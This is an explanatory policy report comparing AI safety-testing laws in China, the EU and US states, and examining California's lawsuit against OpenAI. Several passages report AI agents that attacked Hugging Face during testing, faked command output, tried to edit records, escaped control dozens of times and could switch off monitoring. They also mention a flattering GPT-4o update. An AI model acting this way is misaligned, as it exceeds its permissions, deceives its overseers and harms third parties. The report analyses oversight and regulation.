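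A public service needs an assessment only if it could shape public opinion or mobilise people. Under Article 17, the provider of such a service must assess its safety and file its algorithm with the authorities (解 and 赵, 2023, *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析*). App stores help to enforce such rules. Two weeks before the Measures took effect, a leading store removed nearly 100 apps related to ChatGPT because they lacked the licences to operate in China.

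| Use of a model | What Chinese rules require |
|---|---|
| Research and development | No assessment under the Interim Measures, but possibly an ethics review |
| Internal work in a company | No assessment under the Interim Measures |
| Public service that could shape opinion | Safety assessment and filing with the national regulator |
| Public app that calls a model already on file | Registration with the local regulator |
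| Companion chatbot or similar service | An additional assessment at launch and at certain later points |

The same model can therefore need a test for one use and none for another. OpenAI's agents were taking an internal test when they attacked Hugging Face, so the Interim Measures would not have required an assessment of a Chinese model in a similar test. Ethics rules that took effect in spring 2026 do cover research. According to the law firm Han Kun (2026), an institution's own ethics committee does the first review, and experts re-examine high-risk projects, including highly autonomous systems for safety-sensitive settings. These rules might have covered the agents, but the developer's own committee would have reviewed the project first.

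### The assessment step by step

In February 2024, China's cybersecurity standards committee set out a detailed procedure in a technical document, TC260-003. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, followed on 1 November 2025. Both list the same 31 risks, in five groups. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated both documents, as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) and *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026).

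| Group | Number of risks | Examples | Minimum test questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | Subverting state power, harming the national image, promoting terrorism or pornography | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, belief, gender, age, health | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Breach of copyright, disclosure of trade secrets | 20 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Harm to physical or mental health, defamation, invasion of privacy | 20 |
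| Failure to meet the needs of sensitive services | 2 | Grossly wrong or useless answers in medicine or finance | 20 |

The assessment begins with the training data. Before collecting material from a source, the developer checks a random sample and rejects the source if more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy", a category that covers most of the 31 risks. It checks again after collection. People then examine at least 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images, and at least 96% must be acceptable. Software checks a further 10% of the data, of which at least 98% must be acceptable.

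Next, the developer builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks and every language the service supports, and updates it at least monthly. The developer puts at least 1,000 randomly chosen questions from the bank to the model. People judge the answers, and at least 90% must contain none of the 31 risks. The developer also uses keyword lists and classifiers to check the answers to another sample of at least 1,000 questions, with the same pass mark.

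The developer also tests which questions the model refuses to answer. The developer builds one bank of at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and another of at least 500 that it should answer, then draws at least 300 from each. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions drawn from the first bank and no more than 5% of those from the second. The second bank includes questions about China's political system, ethnic groups and history, so a model can't pass by refusing every politically sensitive question.

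TC260-003 lets the developer run the assessment itself or hire an outside agency. If the developer runs it, the company's legal representative, the manager in charge of the assessment and the manager in charge of its legal part must all sign the report, although one person may fill two of these roles. The signatures show who is responsible for a false report, but the developer still writes the questions and marks the answers. Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and DeepSeek also helped to draft the national standard.

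### What a pass means

The 90% pass mark applies to the model's raw answers, before any filter removes the bad ones, and the questions concentrate on risky subjects. Ordinary users should therefore see far fewer bad answers than the one in ten that the mark allows. Testing the raw model also makes the result more relevant to people who download open weights such as DeepSeek's.

A more serious weakness is that the mark averages all the risks together. A bank of 2,000 questions may contain as few as 20 about harm to a person's physical or mental health, so a sample of 1,000 would include about ten of them. If the model gave a dangerous answer to all ten, it would lose only one percentage point and could still pass. A separate pass mark for each risk would prevent this, though risks with few questions would need more of them.

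The standard also suggests that developers use a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then retest it. This is a sensible way to fix problems, but reusing the same questions makes the second score less informative, because the model may have learned the right answers to them without becoming safer on others. The standard does not require new questions for the final assessment.

People outside the company may find it hard to check the results, because a researcher who probes a chatbot as an ordinary customer could lose access after a few questions. TC260-003 told providers to take measures such as suspending users who enter illegal or unhealthy material three times in a row or five times in a day. The 2025 standard lets each provider set its own limit.

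### What the regulators check

The provider applies through its local cyberspace office, and the national regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (国家网信办), completes the filing. By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed it, and local offices had registered 955 apps or functions that use a model already on file, according to the regulator's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). At the end of 2025, 748 services had completed the filing, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). These are counts of services and should not be read as the number of models or companies, according to ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026).

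The regulator's notice does not state what officials tested, how many applicants failed or how long the reviews took. The national standard gives some idea of what officials could check, because it is meant as a reference for regulators as well as developers. Its suggested methods include inspecting training records, interviewing the staff who monitor the service, and entering test questions.

Officials probably can't examine every service in depth. In September and October, 133 services completed the national filing, or about 15 a week. The American testing centre had completed just over 40 evaluations in total by May 2026. Some of the Chinese services may be simple, and provincial offices share the work, but at that rate most reviews probably rely heavily on the developer's documents.

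The process can still delay a very large company. Apple completed the filing for its iPhone AI features on 8 July 2026, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】蘋果多款國行版iPhone新增大模型備案編號，包括Apple智能、通義萬相、通義千問* (2026). The filing number contains the digits 20250616. If these are the date Apple applied, the process took more than a year.

### Companion chatbots and the number of users

Since 15 July 2026, China has had separate rules for human-like AI services. シティユーワ法律事務所's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a Japanese translation of the final text, defines these services as ones that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of communicating in continuing emotional interaction. Customer service bots and work assistants are normally exempt. But Mondaq's *当AI成为“陪伴者”* warns that a work assistant could fall under the rules if it remembers an employee's feelings and keeps up a relationship over many conversations.

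According to *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行* (郭, 2026), the rules prohibit services from excessively pandering to users or encouraging emotional dependence. GPT-4o had a very similar problem. Mondaq's lawyers regard the required assessment as separate from the one for a general filing. The required assessment covers topics including how the service responds to a user in crisis and how it protects minors.

Han Kun lists five situations in which the provider has to carry out this assessment and send a report to the provincial regulator:

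- it launches a human-like service or adds human-like functions
- new technology causes a major change in the service
- the service has at least 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users
- the service may endanger national security or the public interest
- the authorities specify some other situation

Reaching a user threshold therefore does trigger an assessment. The thresholds are the same as in the earlier draft published by 环球网. Latham & Watkins, another law firm, interprets the first situation as requiring an assessment before launch, so a growing service would need one then and another when it reaches a threshold.

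Before launch, the provider can assess only simulated conversations and perhaps a small trial, while at the threshold it can look at what happened to real users. At the rate OpenAI estimated for ChatGPT, 100,000 weekly users of a companion service would include about 150 people with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. That is enough people for reviewers to learn how the chatbot usually responds to them, but some may already have come to harm.

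A threshold also doesn't slow a service's growth. If the number of users doubles every week and the assessment takes four weeks, a service will grow from 100,000 users to 1.6 million during the assessment. The adaptive quotas that some economists recommend would make the service wait for the results before it grew further. China's threshold is easier on successful companies, but most of the new users arrive before anyone has read the report.

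The trigger for major changes may matter more once a service is large. ChatGPT, for example, would have passed any size threshold long before the April 2025 update made it overly flattering. It is debatable whether such an update counts as a major change caused by new technology, and a provider that considered it routine might not retest the service under this rule.

Some companies changed their products in anticipation of the rules. According to Mondaq, the operators of several leading apps announced that they would shut down their AI characters and agents on 15 July, and some moved them to dedicated apps. By the end of October, one human-like service had been added to the national register.

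The Chinese legal scholars 董 and 汪 (2026) also criticise the rules in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*. They find the definitions unclear and the way of identifying vulnerable people too simple, and they want regulators to consider a user's mental state and set up a risk test in advance. Their point about vulnerability is a good one, because the rules give special protection to minors and the elderly, as Han Kun explains, but a lonely or delusional 35-year-old may be in as much danger.

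### Political content and dangerous capabilities

The general assessment is most thorough on what a chatbot may say. If a developer uses the minimum number of questions for each risk, three-quarters of the questions concern "socialist core values" or discrimination. Some of these risks, such as the promotion of terrorism, would worry regulators anywhere. Testing for others protects the government from criticism. A model could fail for giving an accurate answer that officials think harms the national image, so a high score partly reflects successful censorship.

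The assessment is much weaker on what a model can do. TC260-003 told providers to be cautious about AI that might deceive people or copy itself, and to pay attention to AI's possible use in writing malware or making biological or chemical weapons, but it contained no test for any of these. The 2025 standard is much more detailed in other ways but omits this passage.

Testers might cover some dangerous requests under other headings, for example by asking for help with a terrorist attack and checking that the model refuses. A refusal wouldn't show what the model can do once someone has removed its safeguards. The Chinese standard does not require developers to run anything like the cybersecurity exercises that the American centre gave DeepSeek V4 Pro.

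A completed filing does not show whether a developer has tested for these abilities. Chinese developers and research institutes are free to test for them outside the filing process, and may know much more about their models than the public register shows. *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), from the state research institute 中国信息通信研究院, acknowledges that AI safety is becoming harder to test and that traditional management methods do not suit it well.

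### Is a compulsory test worth having?

The best argument for the Chinese system is that providers can't legally skip it. By the end of June 2026, more than 700 million people in China were using generative AI, ABC Color reports. Most of the American and British government tests concern national security, whereas China's assessment covers discrimination, privacy and users' health. It also applies to small companies that no government institute or independent evaluator would have time to examine.

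The public register lets customers find out whether a fault discovered in a model affects them, because apps have to display the name and filing number of the model they use. The minimum numbers of questions and the pass marks are also public, unlike the rules of the American review, so anyone can object if they think a pass mark is too low.

In *厘清算法安全（影响）评估制度逻辑，加快提升人工智能治理水平*, Jia Kai (贾) considers TC260-003 an important first step because it gave China's AI assessments definite content for the first time. The name Jia Kai also appears on the document's list of drafters. Jia accepts that the document was not binding and that its effect depends on how regulators, developers and outside assessors use it. CSET has similar doubts about the 2025 standard and questions whether anyone can enforce its stricter parts when Chinese companies compete so fiercely and update their models so quickly.

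Regulators could make the test more reliable with little extra work by adding a few hundred secret questions of their own and publishing the failure rate for each group of risks. Testing for dangerous capabilities would be a bigger change, because it would have to happen before a company's own staff start using the model.

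## Who must test under European and American state law

European law requires developers to test some AI systems before release. The main American state laws don't prescribe any particular test, but they require the largest developers to publish safety rules. Illinois will also require those developers to hire an outside auditor.

### Testing, publishing and auditing

These duties can produce very different results. Suppose a developer's published rules promise one day of cybersecurity tests before each launch. If the law requires only publication, outsiders can see that one day is too short, but they can't require more. If the law requires an audit of whether the developer follows its own rules, the auditor will confirm that the tests lasted a day. The developer has to test for longer only if the law sets a minimum standard for the tests.

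| Law | Who has the duty | Test required, and before which step | Who checks | What they must publish or report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the Code of Practice | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | Yes, before the model goes on the European market | The developer; outside evaluators under the Code, with two exceptions; the European Commission afterwards | A report to the Commission; serious incidents within 2 to 15 days |
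| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (not yet in force) | Developers of systems for uses such as hiring and lending | Yes, before sale or first use | Usually the developer; an outside body for some systems | Serious incidents, normally within 15 days |
| EU AI Act, Articles 26 and 27 (not yet in force) | Adopting organisations that use high-risk systems | No accuracy test; some must assess the effects on people's rights before first use | The adopting organisation, which notifies a national authority | Serious incidents, to the developer and the authorities |
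| California, SB 53 | Large frontier developers | No set test | The attorney general, who can sue | A safety framework; a report at release; summaries on internal use; critical incidents within 15 days |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Large frontier developers | No set test | An independent auditor, every year from 2028 | A safety framework, including how the developer uses outside testers |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | Large frontier developers | No set test | A new state office | A safety framework; incidents within 72 hours |

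### The largest models in Europe

The European Union's AI Act has rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning they could cause serious harm on a large scale. The Act presumes a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Article 55 requires the developer to evaluate the model, including by red-teaming, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. A developer that publishes the model's weights has the same duties.

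The duties began on 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not fine anyone under them until 2 August 2026. It can now fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million.

Article 55 gives few details about the tests. Most of the details are in a voluntary Code of Practice, which developers can sign and follow to show that they comply. The Code focuses on four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of human control, and harmful manipulation. Signatories agree to complete a full assessment before they put a model on the European market, and to run lighter tests earlier, for example at certain stages of training or when more people get access.

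Appendix 3.5 of the Code also requires signatories to "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations", as quoted by Charnock and colleagues. A developer can skip this if its model is about as safe as, or safer than, one that has already been through the full assessment. It can also proceed without external evaluators if it searched early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. It must then account for the added uncertainty when deciding whether the risks are acceptable.

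The exception for similar models is sensible for small updates. Neither Mythos Preview nor GPT-6 Astra could easily have used it, because both were much more capable than earlier models. The exception for a failed search could matter more, since few organisations can test the most capable models. A search could also fail because the developer offered suitable testers poor access and very little time.

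Signing the Code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign in 2025. Article 55 still applies to companies that refuse, but they can try to show compliance in another way. Outside evaluation is therefore a firm commitment only for companies that sign.

Signatories give the Commission's AI Office a report on each model by the time it goes on the market. They can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if they provide an interim one, so Europeans may use the model for three weeks before the AI Office has all the evidence. The Commission does not approve models before launch, but afterwards it can evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and it can require the developer to restrict or withdraw the model.

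The Code gives developers two days to file a first incident report for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. Each period starts when the developer learns that its model was involved, which favours developers with poor monitoring. Under such a rule, the 54 days before OpenAI noticed the Medicare intrusion would not have counted towards the deadline. OpenAI then took 30 days to tell the Australian government, six times the Code's limit for a serious cybersecurity breach.

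### High-risk systems and the organisations that use them

The AI Act also covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that employers use to choose job applicants or banks use to decide on loans. Developers must test these systems before sale or first use, against measures and thresholds that they set in advance. Most developers then certify their own systems as meeting the rules. An outside body must take part in certifying some biometric systems, as well as products that already need outside approval, such as many medical devices.

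Article 26 sets out the duties of adopting organisations, which the Act calls deployers. They have to follow the developer's instructions, put competent people in charge of oversight, monitor the system and stop using it if it seems dangerous. They do not have to check its accuracy on their own data before using it. A hospital could therefore comply with Article 26 without doing the kind of local validation that revealed the weakness of Epic's first sepsis model.

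Article 27 adds an assessment of the effects on people's rights. It applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and firms that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. Before first use, they have to describe who might be affected, how the system could harm them and what staff will do if harm occurs. This can draw attention to groups that a developer forgot, but it can be done without testing the system; a bank, for example, could complete the assessment without running the system on any past credit applications.

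None of these high-risk duties applies yet. Most were due to start in August 2026, and those for products a year later. An amending law moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, as the National Law Review reported in July 2026. Lawmakers delayed the duties because the technical standards that developers need for the tests were late. Companies already use AI to screen job applicants, but the Act does not require anyone to test those systems before use until the duties take effect.

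### California, Illinois and New York

California's SB 53 is the first American law to regulate developers of frontier models, according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*. It took effect on 1 January 2026. Faegre Drinker's *California’s Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act & More Developments* (2025) says it requires large AI companies to report safety standards and catastrophic risks.

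The main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue whose models took over 10^26 calculations to train. These developers must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident.

When these developers release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and state the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A developer could lawfully report that none were involved, but the public would know this, and a customer could choose a different model.

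Unlike many safety rules, SB 53 also covers internal use. The framework must explain how the developer manages the risks from models that its own staff use, including the risk that a model gets around the developer's controls. The developer sends summaries of its assessments of these risks to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. Officials can therefore learn about a model that is never released, but only what the developer has recognised. In May 2026, OpenAI had not understood its own warning signs, so even an honest summary might have left them out.

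SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. But it defines these incidents narrowly. A loss of control counts if it kills or injures somebody. If nobody is hurt, the most likely way for an incident to count is that the model deceived its developer to get around controls. The deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it and show a materially greater catastrophic risk. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, but agents faked command output and tried to edit records, so a lawyer could argue either way about whether OpenAI had to report it.

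Companies' duty to follow their own frameworks led to a dispute within weeks. In February, a watchdog claimed that OpenAI had broken the law with its model GPT-5.3-Codex, and OpenAI denied it, according to Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim* (2026). A company can make such claims harder to prove by promising less in its framework, for example by committing to outside tests only "as appropriate".

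New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It is similar to SB 53 but gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. An office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the law.

Illinois goes further with SB 315. From 2028, large developers will have to "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit of compliance" (quoted in Charnock and colleagues). The auditor must check whether the developer met the law's requirements but need not test a model. This could still be very useful, since none of OpenAI's four current evaluators checks whether the company follows its own safety rules. An auditor could find, for example, that staff had regularly ignored a deadline for responding to alerts. But with one audit a year, the problem might continue for months before anyone outside the company noticed.

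California has started to regulate evaluators. In autumn 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, on standards for "independent verification organizations" that would employ evaluators, and AB 1405, which creates a registry of evaluators. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* reports that he also asked a group of experts to advise by November whether developers of the most powerful systems should have to host embedded evaluators, and whether the state should define an adequate audit. These questions are more important, because a registry does little to make an unwilling developer give evaluators access.

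### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. Both of his claims use general laws that are much older than SB 53. One is under the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The other is for public nuisance, which is conduct that interferes with rights shared by a community or a large number of people.

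The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested its models under strict control, but removed their safeguards and tested them in an environment they could escape. The complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies. OpenAI has confirmed the reduced safeguards and the missed warnings in its published account. The state still has to prove that the company's public statements were misleading.

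The state also alleges that the company's disclosures were incomplete. OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) notes that the larger figure does not mean 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Many of the incidents may have been minor, but outsiders can't judge that while about two-thirds of them remain undisclosed.

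Bonta's office served a subpoena on 30 September to find out more. The complaint says OpenAI has so far provided only a little public information, its own blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outside parties. If most of the incidents injured nobody, OpenAI may not have had to report them under SB 53. A broader definition of a reportable incident would have given the state basic facts about each one without a subpoena.

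OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, had strengthened its safeguards and would keep working with the attorney general, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He is right that the problem is wider, since Anthropic's models had also broken into other organisations' systems. That is a good argument for rules that cover every developer, but it doesn't refute the claim that OpenAI misdescribed its own precautions.

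California wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. The order would require the company to have monitoring systems and secure test environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). The state is also asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each by both the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI's business arm, the penalty would total $400,000. The court might count the violations very differently, but the order is likely to matter more to OpenAI than the penalty.

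No court has ruled on the claims yet. If California wins, developers will know they can be liable for unsafe testing even where no law prescribes how to test. But they would learn what counts as safe only gradually, through expensive cases.

The case could also discourage openness. The Associated Press reports that Bonta cites OpenAI's disclosure that its internal agents could switch off monitoring, and its research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. A company may publish less safety research after seeing its work quoted in a lawsuit. Mandatory incident reports would reduce this problem because staying silent would also carry a legal risk.

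### The FRONTIER Act in Congress

Federal law still does not require developers to test frontier models, and testing under the June executive order is voluntary. On 23 July 2026, Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, and a colleague introduced the FRONTIER Act, which is drawn from a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act, according to Baeza Garcia's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026). The FRONTIER Act would require independent audits, incident reports and ongoing assessments of catastrophic risk, with duties that depend on the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

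The bill would also let the secretary of commerce suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if the model presents "an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). This power would cover the stage at which the Hugging Face attack happened, but the secretary could use it only if somebody had noticed the danger.

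OpenAI supports the measure, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Anthropic has been showing lawmakers a draft of its own. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* relays a Politico report on the details:

- Developers would have to test frontier models, publish information about the results and have independent evaluators assess the models.
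- Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department. Developers could pay them, as long as the payment did not depend on the result.
- If evaluators found an imminent risk of the kinds the bill lists, they would have to tell the department within 72 hours of finishing their assessment.
- The department could then ask a federal judge to suspend the model. No other part of the government could suspend it.

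The danger would have to be a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Going to a judge would protect developers from arbitrary orders. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that protection, because the government forced it to take its best models offline for nearly three weeks in June. The 72-hour rule would improve on OpenAI's current agreements, under which evaluators report to a committee of the company's own foundation.

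By mid-November, the FRONTIER Act had 11 co-sponsors from both parties, and Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, had called for a committee vote. If the bill has not passed when a new Congress begins in January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it. The law firm Crowell & Moring expects the new Democratic majorities to press for rules on frontier models, but thinks divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain. Other bills would make developers liable for hacking by their AI agents, which would help victims such as Hugging Face more directly than an audit would.

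A federal law could also weaken state laws. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors want uniform national standards instead of differing state rules, and Anthropic's draft would override some state laws, including California's. Depending on the wording, Congress could cancel the Illinois audits before the first one takes place.

### Does a legal duty produce a good test?

The main advantage of a legal duty to test is that it also applies to companies that would rather not. Anthropic and OpenAI may decline to renew their arrangements with evaluators, and some of their competitors have no similar ones. A legal duty also protects careful developers from losing customers to those that skip the tests. About three in four Californians want the government to require tests of advanced AI, according to a Carnegie Endowment survey cited by Jefferson Public Radio.

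Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warns that organisations tend to do the minimum when they carry out an assessment only because the law requires it. He says this can make it harder for assessors to win support for deeper changes. An auditor following a fixed checklist, for example, probably would not have found the flaw METR discovered in Anthropic's monitoring.

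Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, worries about companies that test voluntarily to reassure the public but don't really want to find problems. She thinks strong legal requirements can prevent this. Evaluators have told her that they are careful about what they say because they want developers to let them back in. A legal right of access would reduce this concern, because a developer could not simply refuse to have them again.

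These objections concern different parts of an assessment. A law can set the conditions, such as how much time evaluators get, which versions of the model they can use and whether they can publish, while leaving them free to decide what to look for. More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators made a similar request in a letter in autumn 2026, asking developers to admit several groups of evaluators and give them full editorial control and the same access as the company's own safety staff.

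Publishing audit reports would also discourage minimal compliance. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists says evaluators should share their work so that others can judge its quality. An auditor who spent only two days on a superficial check would then risk some embarrassment. A law that requires an audit but keeps the report secret would lose most of this benefit.

Penalties also have to be large enough to change what companies do. SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation. A company with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in that much in less than half an hour, so it might reasonably choose to pay the fine rather than delay an important launch. Europe's maximum of 3% of turnover is much harder to treat as an ordinary cost. But the Commission has had the power to impose fines only since August 2026, and a high maximum will not deter companies for long if the Commission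 never fines anyone.

### What the laws leave out

The European and state laws cover models least while they are still in research. The AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. A signatory of the Code must do some earlier checks on a model it plans to sell, but a model meant only for research, like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack, may not be covered at all. SB 53 requires a company to describe how it handles risks at this stage. Neither law requires anyone outside the company to test a sandbox before agents start using it.

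SB 53 and European law treat a release to selected partners differently. Under SB 53, a developer that gives a model to another organisation to use has normally deployed it, and must publish its report by then. European duties depend on whether the developer has put the model on the European market. Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 only to a set of American organisations, so it probably did not put the model on the European market, even though flaws the model finds in software could affect Europeans as much as anyone.

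The frontier laws also do little about harms to one person at a time. A law like SB 53 would not have required OpenAI to test the GPT-4o update of April 2025 for flattery or for its effect on people in crisis, because the update did not threaten to kill more than 50 people in a single incident. The European Code covers harmful manipulation only when it is large enough in scale to count as a systemic risk. People harmed by a chatbot mostly have to rely on consumer protection and liability law, which courts apply after the harm has happened.

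The rules also leave a gap for changes to downloaded models. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model normally takes on the duties of a developer only if the modification used more than a third of the original model's training computation. Removing a model's safeguards takes far less computation. The original developer has to consider this danger before it publishes the weights, but nobody has to test the modified copy.
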